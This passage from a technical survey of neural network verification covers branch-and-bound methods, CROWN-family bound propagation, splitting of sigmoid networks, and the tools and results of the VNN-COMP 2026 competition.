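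| Planet | triangles, built once | next ReLU phase from the SAT solver, with no special priority | relaxation has no solution; learned clauses |
| MILP solver | triangles, from fractional 0/1 variables | a fractional variable, by the solver's general rules | bound rules out a counterexample |

The common description let researchers combine parts of different methods. Bunel and colleagues paired Planet's triangle relaxation, recomputed after every split, with different ways of splitting. Conflict analysis fits the description less well, because a clause learned in one part of the search can rule out other parts that the verifier has not bounded yet.

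### Splitting inputs or ReLUs

A verifier can split a problem by halving the range of one input or by fixing the phase of one ReLU. Halving an input range shrinks the input region, so it can tighten the bounds in every layer. Fixing a ReLU mainly tightens bounds in later layers. However, the relaxation is exact once every phase is fixed, which makes the method complete. Halving inputs may never finish if the minimum output over the region is exactly zero.

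If the range of each input is halved once, the number of resulting boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network give 32 boxes, while the 784 pixels of a digit image give about 10²³⁶.

Reluplex solved 79 percent of 188 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of two hours each, more than Planet or the MILP encoding. BaBSB, the best new method from Bunel and colleagues, solved 98 percent within one hour. Before each split, BaBSB computes a quick, rough lower bound for each half of every input range, then halves the range expected to improve the bound most. This produced about a tenth as many subproblems as always halving the widest range.

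BaBSB solved as many queries as Reluplex in about a hundredth of the time. As in the comparison with Planet, some of this gap comes from using Gurobi instead of GLPK. The type of split made little difference on these networks, since a version that halved the widest input range and one that split ReLUs performed almost equally well. Most of the gain came from recomputing the bounds and carefully choosing which input to split.

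The result was the opposite on digit images. In the longer version of their paper, published in 2020, Bunel and colleagues tested networks with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs and found that BaBSB did much worse than the MILP encoding, even on easy queries. They therefore designed BaBSR, which splits ReLUs and avoids linear programs when it updates the bounds inside the network.

BaBSR gives each unstable ReLU a score that estimates how much splitting it would raise the lower bound. The main part of the score is the height of the triangle at z = 0, which is −lu/(u − l), multiplied by a weight for the ReLU's effect on the output. With l = −1 and u = 3 the height is 0.75, while with l = −0.1 and u = 3 it is only about 0.1, so if the weights are equal, splitting the first ReLU should raise the bound more. One backward pass through the network computes all the scores.

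On the larger digit network, BaBSR solved more queries than the MILP encoding at every level of difficulty, although both used the same bounds inside the network. On the smaller network, BaBSR solved more of the easy queries, but the MILP encoding solved slightly more of the hardest ones. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's branching scores become unreliable after many splits. On the larger network, each linear program takes so long that the search never makes that many splits within the one-hour limit.

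They also built small networks in which neurons of the same layer behave almost alike. The MILP encoding beat every other method on these networks, and splitting inputs did worst. BaBSR also did badly, because its score assumes that fixing one ReLU leaves the others unchanged, but fixing one in these networks nearly determines the others. No splitting rule was best on every kind of network.

Later verifiers for image networks mostly split ReLUs. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) considers only ReLU splits, on the grounds that input splitting is inefficient when there are many inputs.

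### Where MILP solvers remain in use

Even with good splits, every subproblem required solving a linear program, and Bunel and colleagues identified this as the main obstacle to verifying larger networks. They suggested computing bounds on graphics processors, which is now the standard approach for large networks.

In 2026, verifiers still use MILP solvers on smaller networks and in combination with faster bounding methods. A verifier can run the faster method first with a short time limit and send only the undecided queries to the MILP solver. An early example of combining the two is ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich that passes bounds from its own analysis to an MILP solver. It beat the plain MILP encoding on the digit network with 4,804 ReLUs but not on the one with 1,226.

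A verifier can also require whole numbers for only a few important ReLUs and let the other variables be fractional. Fractional variables give the triangle relaxation, so any proof is sound, but the method is no longer complete. Other verifiers use the MILP solver only to generate *cutting planes*, which are linear constraints that exclude some fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. They add these constraints to the relaxation used in their own search.

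## Bound propagation and the return to sigmoid networks

*Bound propagation* replaces the linear program that branch and bound solves for each subproblem with a series of matrix multiplications. The bounds are often looser, but computing them takes so little time that a verifier can examine hundreds of times as many subproblems. The method also works for activation functions with no linear pieces, which allowed researchers to return to sigmoid networks and verify much larger ones than before.

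### One line above and one line below

The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. For each neuron, CROWN uses two straight lines, one that stays on or above the activation function over the neuron's known input range and one that stays on or below it. For an unstable ReLU with input z and output h, the upper line is the upper side of Planet's triangle. The lower line is h = az, where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. A linear program can use both of the triangle's lower sides, which have slopes 0 and 1, while CROWN can use only one lower line. However, CROWN needs no solver. It substitutes the lines into the network's equations, working back from the output to the input.

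In the two-ReLU network for y = |x|, with x in [−1, 1], the upper lines (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2 add up to 1, just as they did for Planet. The lower lines are h₁ ≥ a₁x and h₂ ≥ −a₂x, so

y ≥ (a₁ − a₂)x.

The smallest value of the right side on [−1, 1] is −|a₁ − a₂|. This lower bound is −1 when a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, but reaches the true minimum of 0 when the slopes are equal.

Negative weights swap the roles of the upper and lower lines. To prove y < 1.5, a verifier looks for a positive lower bound on 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. This expression is smallest when h₁ and h₂ are largest, so CROWN substitutes their upper lines and gets a lower bound of 0.5, which proves the property.

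In a deeper network, CROWN repeats this step layer by layer. Once it has replaced the outputs of the last hidden layer with lines, the bound is a linear function of that layer's inputs, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. CROWN replaces those outputs in the same way, continuing until the bound depends only on the network's inputs, and then inserts their ranges. Interval arithmetic inserts ranges at every layer, but CROWN does so only at the end, so terms such as x/2 and −x/2 can cancel first.

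CROWN needs l and u for every neuron before it can draw the lines. It computes them layer by layer with the same procedure, treating each neuron in turn as the output. For m layers of n neurons, the total time grows in proportion to m²n³.

In CROWN, Zhang and colleagues set the lower slope to 1 if u is at least −l, and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave both lines the same slope. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 images by computing how far every pixel could change before each method could no longer rule out one randomly chosen wrong label. On a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer that classified small photographs, CROWN's average was 26 percent higher than Fast-Lin's. CROWN took 17 seconds per image on one processor core, and about a minute on a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

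### Optimizing the slopes

Minimizing the area at each neuron does not always give the best bound on the output. If x lies in [−1, 2] instead of [−1, 1], CROWN's rule sets a₁ to 1 for the ReLU on x. The input to the ReLU on −x lies in [−2, 1], so the rule sets a₂ to 0. The resulting bound is y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1, whereas any two equal slopes would have given y ≥ 0. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) reports more generally that lines that fit the neurons more tightly can sometimes loosen the final bounds.

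Xu, Zhang and colleagues therefore treated the slopes as variables in *Fast and Complete* (2020) and improved them by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving each slope in the direction that raises the lower bound. Later papers call this method alpha-CROWN, after the letter α for the slopes. On [−1, 2], the bound is a₂ − a₁ when a₁ is larger than a₂, so the procedure lowers a₁ and raises a₂ until the bound reaches 0. The verifier is sound even if it stops early, because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

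For fixed ranges l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program with Planet's triangles. Alpha-CROWN can give a tighter bound than that linear program because it can also tighten the ranges. The ranges in later layers depend on the slopes in earlier ones, so gradient ascent can improve them along with the final bound. The linear program needs fixed values of l and u, since making them variables would make the problem non-linear. In an example that Xu and colleagues plotted, alpha-CROWN soon overtook the linear program built from the original ranges. A new linear program built from the improved ranges was only slightly tighter than alpha-CROWN.

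### Multipliers for the splits

When a verifier splits on a ReLU and fixes its phase, alpha-CROWN replaces the two bounding lines with the correct linear piece. Unlike a linear program, it does not enforce the condition under which that piece is correct.

Branch and bound is incomplete if its bounds come only from bound propagation that ignores the conditions imposed by ReLU splits. For example, the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x| on [−1, 1]. When the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive, x ≥ 0 and the network reduces to y = x, so y cannot be negative. Bound propagation still lets x range over all of [−1, 1] and returns a lower bound of −1. It therefore cannot prove that y > −0.5, and no ReLU remains to split. Xu and colleagues restored completeness by sending subproblems to a linear programming solver, which enforces the split conditions. To save time, they did this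 only after the list of open subproblems had reached 12,000.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, built the conditions into the bound itself. In the example the split requires x ≥ 0. For any multiplier β ≥ 0, the product βx is then not negative, and subtracting it leaves a valid lower bound:

y ≥ x − βx = (1 − β)x.

The minimum over [−1, 1] is −|1 − β|. With β = 0 this is the old bound of −1, and with β = 1 it is 0, the true minimum for this case. Each split adds one such multiplier, and gradient ascent adjusts the multipliers together with the slopes.

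The multipliers can also show that splits contradict each other. Suppose one split requires x ≥ 0.6 and another requires x ≤ 0.2. The verifier may add β(0.6 − x) and β(x − 0.2) to its lower bound, since neither can be positive if the splits hold. Their sum is 0.4β, so the bound becomes positive once β is large enough, and the verifier discards the case. Marabou's certificates use multipliers in the same way to show that a combination of phases is impossible.

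Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed ranges, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear program with its split constraints. Branch and bound with beta-CROWN is therefore sound and complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding errors, and needs no linear programming solver.

### Hundreds of subproblems at a time

Graphics processors are fast at applying the same operation to many numbers at once. Bound propagation suits them because it consists mostly of multiplications by the network's weight matrices, which are the same for every subproblem. Xu and colleagues processed subproblems in batches of 200 or 400. A linear programming solver is much harder to run this way. In the simplex method, for instance, each pivot depends on the result of the one before.

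Wang and colleagues tested beta-CROWN on three networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs (Base, Wide and Deep), with 100 properties for each network. Each property requires that small changes to one image never produce a particular wrong label. The time limit was one hour per property. The linear-programming baseline was BaBSR, the ReLU-splitting method by Bunel and colleagues.

| Verifier | Base: average time, undecided | Wide: average time, undecided | Deep: average time, undecided |
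| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaBSR | 2,368 seconds, 36% | 2,871 seconds, 49% | 2,751 seconds, 39% |
| alpha-CROWN, with linear programs as a fallback | 695 seconds, 17% | 496 seconds, 9% | 106 seconds, 1% |
| beta-CROWN, BaBSR's splitting rule | 226 seconds, 6% | 118 seconds, 3% | 6 seconds, none |
| beta-CROWN, newer splitting rule | 118 seconds, 3% | 78 seconds, 2% | 6 seconds, none |

The first three verifiers choose their splits in essentially the same way, so most of the difference comes from the bounds and the hardware. On the Base network, BaBSR examined an average of about 1,000 subproblems per property, at 2.3 seconds per subproblem, while Beta-CROWN examined about 510,000, at less than half a millisecond each. Part of this gap is due to hardware, since Beta-CROWN ran on a graphics processor and BaBSR did not. Wang and colleagues also took BaBSR's times from earlier publications.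 The newer splitting rule shortlists promising ReLUs and computes actual bounds for each before choosing which to split.

If the verifier stops early, the bounds it has found are still sound. Wang and colleagues used this to measure *verified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. The last column gives the share that the network still labels correctly under an attack, which is an upper bound on verified accuracy.

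| Network | Plain bound propagation | Beta-CROWN with splitting | Time per image with splitting (seconds) | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| digits, 5 layers of 100 neurons | 16.0% | 69.9% | 102 | 84.2% |
| digits, small convolutional | 15.8% | 72.7% | 7 | 73.2% |
| photographs, large convolutional | 42.1% | 51.6% | 15 | 55.0% |
| photographs, trained on counterexamples | 21.5% | 46.5% | 32 | 65.0% |

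For the first network, an MILP solver computed some of the neurons' ranges before the search began. On the last network, 18.5 percent of the images were neither proved robust nor successfully attacked, the largest such share for any of the networks. Before beta-CROWN, relaxations based on semidefinite programming usually gave the tightest bounds for such networks. One of them proved 32.8 percent of the images robust on the last network, but took more than 25 hours per image.

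### Cutting planes

Even with the best slopes and multipliers, each ReLU still has its own separate relaxation, which can miss limits on several ReLUs together. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Both ReLUs have inputs between −2 and 2. Their upper lines are (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, which add up to x₁ + 2, so the upper bound on h₁ + h₂ is 3. The true maximum is 2, because the sum is 2x₁ when both ReLUs are active and x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ when only one is.

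The constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 is therefore a valid cutting plane, and it can be added to the bound with a multiplier, just as a split constraint can. Since 2 − h₁ − h₂ is never negative, adding γ(2 − h₁ − h₂) to h₁ + h₂ gives a valid upper bound for any γ ≥ 0. With γ = 1, that bound is 2, obtained without a split.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, the first bound propagation method that accepts cutting planes of any form. It gets these planes from an MILP solver. The bounds are sound as long as the cutting planes are valid, so the solver does not have to determine whether the property holds.

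The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines all these methods. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it also uses an MILP encoding for smaller networks, with ranges computed by alpha-CROWN. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the neurons' ranges. Clip-and-Verify cut the problem size and running time by more than half when the verifier checked neural Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system is stable.

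### Lines around a sigmoid

Backward substitution needs only two lines enclosing each neuron's activation function, so it works for curves as well as ReLUs. For the sigmoid, Zhang and colleagues use chords and tangents. A *chord* joins the points of the curve at the two ends of the input range, and a *tangent* touches the curve at one point and has the same slope there. The sigmoid bends upward for negative inputs, so chords lie above it and tangents below. For positive inputs it bends downward, and the positions are reversed.

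| Input range | Upper line | Lower line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| l ≥ 0 | tangent at any point in the range | chord |
| u ≤ 0 | chord | tangent at any point in the range |
| l < 0 < u | line from the left end of the curve that touches it at some d ≥ 0 | line from the right end of the curve that touches it at some d ≤ 0 |

In the last row, the chord replaces the tangent if the point of contact lies outside the range. There is no formula for d, but a binary search finds it quickly.

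For z in [0, 2], the chord is 0.5 + 0.190z and the tangent at z = 1 is 0.534 + 0.197z. These lines are never more than 0.05 apart, while interval arithmetic allows any output from 0.5 to 0.881. For z in [−2, 2], the upper line touches the curve at about z = 0.92, the lower line is its reflection through the point (0, 0.5), and the gap between them is 0.055. The gap is much larger for wide ranges, reaching 0.32 for z in [−6, 6], almost a third of the sigmoid's output range.

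Bounding the sigmoid this way takes little more time than bounding a ReLU. Zhang and colleagues compared two three-layer digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer, again with one random wrong label per image. The average guaranteed change per pixel was 0.021 for the sigmoid network, computed in 1.8 seconds per image, and 0.026 for the ReLU network, computed in 1.4 seconds. These guaranteed changes are only lower bounds on the networks' robustness, since CROWN by itself neither splits the problem into cases nor finds counterexamples.

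### Splitting a curve

Splitting a ReLU at 0 leaves a straight piece on each side, so the relaxation error of that neuron disappears. A sigmoid has no such point, so the verifier has to choose where to split the range [l, u], and both pieces are still curved. Splitting [−6, 6] at 0 and using the tangents at −3 and 3 reduces the average gap only from 0.32 to 0.20. Later splits help more, because on short ranges halving the width reduces the gap to about a quarter, but the gap never reaches zero.

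The search therefore never reaches an exact linear program, whereas a search over a ReLU network does once every ReLU has a fixed phase. Splitting can still prove a property that holds with some margin, because the bounding lines only have to be accurate enough for that margin.

Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, combined linear bounds with splitting for networks of this kind. They proved that their verifier, VeriNet, is complete for ReLU networks but only sound for sigmoid ones. They also found the lines that enclose the smallest area. The best upper line is the chord if it is valid, otherwise the tangent at the midpoint of the range if that is valid, and otherwise the line from the left end that CROWN also uses. The lower line follows the same rules in mirror image.

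VeriNet repeats four steps:

1. It propagates linear bounds through the network.
2. A linear program looks for an input at which these bounds allow a wrong label. Its only variables are the network's inputs, so it is much smaller than Planet's.
3. If there is such an input, VeriNet runs the network on it. If the label is still correct, gradient descent starts from that input and searches for a real counterexample nearby.
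4. If this fails too, VeriNet splits the neuron whose relaxation error contributes most to the output bounds.

For a sigmoid, it splits the input range at the point where the output is halfway between its values at the two ends. For inputs from −1 to 5, this point is about 0.54, while the middle of the input range is 2. The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 5, so splitting at 2 would leave most of the bend in one half.

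The search in step 3 made a large difference on ReLU networks. On fully connected digit classifiers, VeriNet found every counterexample in less than a second, while an older verifier, Neurify, ran for an hour on some of the same cases without reaching an answer.

Henriksen and Lomuscio tested VeriNet on sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent networks that recognized handwritten digits and had 3,000 hidden neurons each. With an hour per image, VeriNet proved local robustness for considerably more images than DeepPoly, a non-splitting method similar to CROWN. Unlike VeriNet, however, DeepPoly accounts for rounding errors.

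### GenBaB and the distance from twenty neurons

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended alpha-beta-CROWN so that it can split sigmoids and many other functions. Their method, GenBaB, looks up each splitting point in a table. Before verification starts, a program goes through input ranges between −5 and 5 in small steps and finds the point in each range that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on both sides of the split. The table for a sigmoid network took 49 seconds to compute and can be reused for every later query on that network.

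GenBaB also needs to choose which neuron to split. During the first pass, it stores linear bounds on every neuron in terms of the network's inputs. To estimate the effect of a split, it computes new bounding lines for the affected neuron, then uses the stored bounds to go straight back to the input. BaBSR's estimate goes back only one layer and ignores the remaining linear terms.

The first test used sigmoid networks from earlier research that classify handwritten digits. It used 100 images for each network and limited GenBaB to 300 seconds. Each pixel could change by 0.012 to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the number of images proved robust.

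| Network | CROWN | VeriNet | alpha-beta-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Upper limit from attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 layers of 100 neurons | 53 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| 6 layers of 200 neurons | 63 | 81 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| 9 layers of 100 neurons | 49 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| small convolutional | 65 | not tested | 84 | 92 | 97 |

Splitting verified no additional images on the nine-layer network. Shi and colleagues suspect that the bounds on the remaining images were too loose from the start, perhaps because the network had not been trained to be robust. An extension of Marabou that refines its abstraction with spurious counterexamples, as NeVer did in 2010, had reported 96 proofs for this network. Only 92 images survive an attack, so at least four of those proofs appear to be wrong.

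Shi and colleagues ran a harder test on sigmoid networks trained on CIFAR-10 images. For each network, they kept 100 images on which CROWN could not prove the network robust and an attack could not make it misclassify. Each pixel could change by up to 1/255.

| Sigmoid network | No splitting | BaBSR's estimate, split in the middle | New estimate, split in the middle | New estimate and table of splitting points |
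| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 layers of 100 neurons | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| 4 layers of 500 neurons | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| 6 layers of 100 neurons | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| 6 layers of 200 neurons | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |

Choosing which neuron to split matters far more here than choosing where to split it. The table of splitting points adds at most one verified image per network. It helps more with functions of other shapes, such as GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, where it raised the number of verified images on one network from 74 to 82.

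The largest sigmoid networks in these tests have 2,000 to 3,000 hidden neurons, at least a hundred times as many as the twenty in 2012. Part of the progress comes from verifying only a small box around one image. Most neurons then have narrow input ranges, over which two straight lines can bound the sigmoid closely. Pulina and Tacchella's proof for the robot arm covered the full range of joint angles, where the inputs to a sigmoid can vary widely and the two lines would lie far apart. Even for small boxes, GenBaB left 76 of the 100 hard images undecided on the network with four layers of 500 neurons.

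GenBaB can also check properties other than robustness. One set of 23 queries tests whether a network that plans the output of power plants from electricity demand can violate physical limits, such as the balance between supply and demand. These limits involve sines, products and squares, which the verifier also has to bound. An attack found a counterexample to one query, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without splitting, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 16.

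## What verifiers could do in the 2026 competition

Most of the numbers so far come from each method's developers, who chose their own test problems, hardware and time limits. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, runs every tool on the same queries. The organizers presented the latest results in Lisbon in July 2026 and published them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

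### Rules and ranking

Researchers and companies propose *benchmarks*, sets of related queries with a time limit for each query. The limits within one benchmark usually add up to at most six hours. Networks come in the standard ONNX file format and properties in VNN-LIB. The organizers run all the tools on rented Amazon computers, and each team chooses one of three machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools used a machine with 32 virtual processor cores and a graphics processor, and the other three used one with 64 cores and no graphics processor.

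A correct answer, whether SAT or UNSAT, earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. A timeout scores zero, and speed earns no bonus. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and they count a negative total as zero. The main ranking, the regular track, covers 3,373 queries from the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for.

| Tool | Score, of 2,400 | UNSAT | SAT | Share decided | Wrong answers |
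| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59% | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 53% | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 61% | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 50% | 0 |
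| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 46% | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 41% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 17% | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 8% | 955 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, decided 3,164 queries. It also won the extended track, which covers the other six benchmarks, with 600 points to Vibecheck's 574 and PyRAT's 478. Several lower-ranked tools competed on only about half the benchmarks.

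SuperSimple is a basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, wrote as a baseline. It attacks the network to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and alpha-CROWN once each, and never splits the problem. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as alpha-beta-CROWN but only 27 percent as many proofs. On these benchmarks, the work on splitting and tighter bounds has therefore mostly increased the number of proofs.

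The shares in the table are little help in predicting how a verifier would do on a network from practice. Almost a third of the queries come from one sentence-classification benchmark. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and from some of them it removed the queries that plain CROWN could already prove. Other participants also proposed benchmarks.

Kaulen and colleagues describe a smaller contest in 2025, with 16 benchmarks in the regular track and seven ranked tools. Alpha-beta-CROWN also won that year, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth in 2026, although the two reports list the same version of its code. PyRAT stayed third after moving to a machine with a graphics processor, which its 2025 machine lacked.

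### A verifier written by an AI coding agent

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", which usually means that an AI system writes the code from a person's description of what the program should do.

Most of Vibecheck's methods were already known, including bound propagation with optimized slopes, an MILP solver, and two ways of enclosing sets of values, zonotopes and star sets. A *zonotope* writes each value as a constant plus multiples of a few unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. If one neuron's value is 1 + e and another's is 1 − e, their sum is exactly 2, while interval arithmetic would give a range from 0 to 4. A star set adds linear constraints on the unknowns. Wehbe and Bak think Vibecheck's branch-and-bound search, which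 runs on the graphics processor, may be new.

Bak is an expert in the field, so the result does not show that a beginner could have done the same. He had already developed nnenum, which came sixth in 2025 and eleventh in 2026. He is also one of the competition's organizers and helped propose three of the benchmarks.

Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the regular track, although an AI system wrote it quickly and errors in the program could have made its proofs worthless. Two of the benchmarks test for such errors. For *SAT ReLU*, Edoardo Manino generated 100 random logical formulas, half of them with a solution, and translated each into a ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution. Vibecheck answered all 100 correctly. *SoundnessBench* contains properties whose counterexamples are hidden so that ordinary attacks rarely find them. Vibecheck found 39 of these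 counterexamples, proved 14 other properties and left seven queries undecided.

### The ACAS Xu networks after nine years

Three tools, alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, decided all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The queries cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each.

Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove property 1 and timed out on four networks. PyRAT proved it for all 45 networks, taking 1.1 to 2.8 seconds on each and a little over a minute in total. The gains were similar for properties 5 to 10.

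| Property | Reluplex, 2017 (seconds) | Vibecheck, 2026 (seconds) | PyRAT, 2026 (seconds) | Answer in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 19,355 | 5.9 | 3.2 | proved |
| 6 | 180,288 | 8.4 | 10.3 | proved |
| 7 | timeout | 1.5 | 1.8 | counterexample |
| 8 | 40,102 | 1.3 | 1.4 | counterexample |
| 9 | 99,634 | 4.8 | 2.1 | proved |
| 10 | 19,944 | 4.6 | 1.6 | proved |

The 2026 times exclude each program's startup time, which was 7.5 seconds for PyRAT and 1.7 seconds for Vibecheck. Both also ran on a graphics processor, which Reluplex did not use. But nnenum, which ran without one, also proved property 1 for every network, taking at most 78 seconds for each. It had 64 newer processor cores, but these alone could hardly explain a speed-up this large, so better algorithms must explain much of it.

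Property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, turns out to be false. Alpha-beta-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds.

The answers for property 2 differ slightly from those of 2017. Katz and colleagues reported 35 counterexamples and one proof on the 36 networks they tested, whereas the competition has 34 counterexamples and two proofs for the same networks. At least five tools agree on each proof. Either one of the 2017 answers was wrong, or the networks or the property changed a little during conversion to the standard formats.

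The extended track had two new sets of 50 ACAS Xu queries that only the new version of VNN-LIB can express. One set concerns monotonicity, which requires comparing the network's outputs on two inputs. All 50 of its queries have counterexamples, and four tools found one for each query. In the other set, which appears to compare pairs of similar networks, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 46 properties and refuted four, while PyRAT, in second place, decided 40.

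### VGG-16

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, the image classifier with 138 million parameters. DLV had checked only selected points on this network, whereas the 2026 tools had to cover every allowed image.

The benchmark has 18 queries, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. The allowed changes range from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values (three per pixel) at once. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. No other tool decided any of them.

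These proofs are about a network with about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but each covers only small changes to a single photograph. When only one pixel changes, three of the network's inputs vary, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network, and most of the ReLUs probably keep the same phase throughout. All 18 properties seem to be true, so the benchmark also cannot detect a tool that answers UNSAT too readily.

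### Networks that contain sigmoids

Four benchmarks in the regular track contain sigmoids, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

| Benchmark | Queries | Average time limit | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sheared digits | 72 | 5 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| databases and video streaming | 194 | 2 minutes | 100% | 95% | 84% | 62% |
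| power plants | 69 | 10 minutes | 99% | 96% | 58% | 70% |
| object detection | 72 | 5 minutes | 92% | 89% | 69% | 89% |

In the first benchmark, one network shears an image of a digit and another classifies the result. The verifier must prove that the label stays correct for a range of shears. Such a range describes realistic changes better than a separate limit on each pixel does.

The second includes networks that predict a record's position in a database, and the property limits the prediction error. The power-plant benchmark is a larger version of the one on which GenBaB proved 22 of 23 properties. On the larger version, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 62 properties, found six counterexamples and left one query open. In the last benchmark, at least one of the boxes the network draws must still identify the same object after a small change to the image.

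All these networks also contain ReLUs, and some have only a few sigmoids near the output. The high shares therefore do not apply to networks whose hidden neurons are all sigmoids. GenBaB left many queries on such networks undecided.

### Networks trained to be verifiable

Tjeng and colleagues found that developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for verification. Kaulen proposed a benchmark that tests how much this helps with current methods. It uses six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, which penalizes both errors under attack and loose interval bounds.

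Before the competition, alpha-beta-CROWN checked local robustness for 10,000 test images on each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. *Certified accuracy*, also called verified accuracy, is the share of images both labelled correctly and proved robust.

| Images and allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
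| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. Those queries alone took almost 35 days of computing time and produced no answer.

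For the standard network at 8/255, the verifier is no longer the main limit on certified accuracy. Even if every undecided image were robust, certified accuracy would rise only from 35.49 to 36.83 percent. For another 20 percent of the images, the network gives the right label but a counterexample exists. Training has improved, though. The large CIFAR-10 network that Tjeng and colleagues verified at the same distance had a certified accuracy of 22.4 percent.

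At 2/255 the timeouts matter more, because they leave it unclear whether the wide or the standard network is more robust. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy, but it also has more than twice as many undecided images. Its true robustness could be as high as 74.6 percent, compared with at most 72.6 percent for the standard network.

For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these queries, including 18 that had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes per query, alpha-beta-CROWN decided 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT, in third place, 20. Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds for one query that alpha-beta-CROWN could not decide.

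### Wrong answers

The organizers count an answer as wrong if it is a counterexample that fails their check, or if it is UNSAT and another tool has found a valid counterexample to the same query. Most of Agate's 955 errors are counterexamples that failed the check. Its developer, David Shriver, traced them to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples and has since fixed it.

NeuralSAT made 94 errors, 86 on the sentence benchmark and eight on SoundnessBench, and scored zero on both. If it had left those queries unanswered, it would have scored about 1,866 points and placed third. Alpha-beta-CROWN's only error was on SoundnessBench. It answered 59 of the 60 queries there correctly, six more than Vibecheck, but the penalty reduced its score to 440 points, compared with Vibecheck's 530. No tool found a valid counterexample for the remaining query, so alpha-beta-CROWN must have submitted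 one that failed the check.

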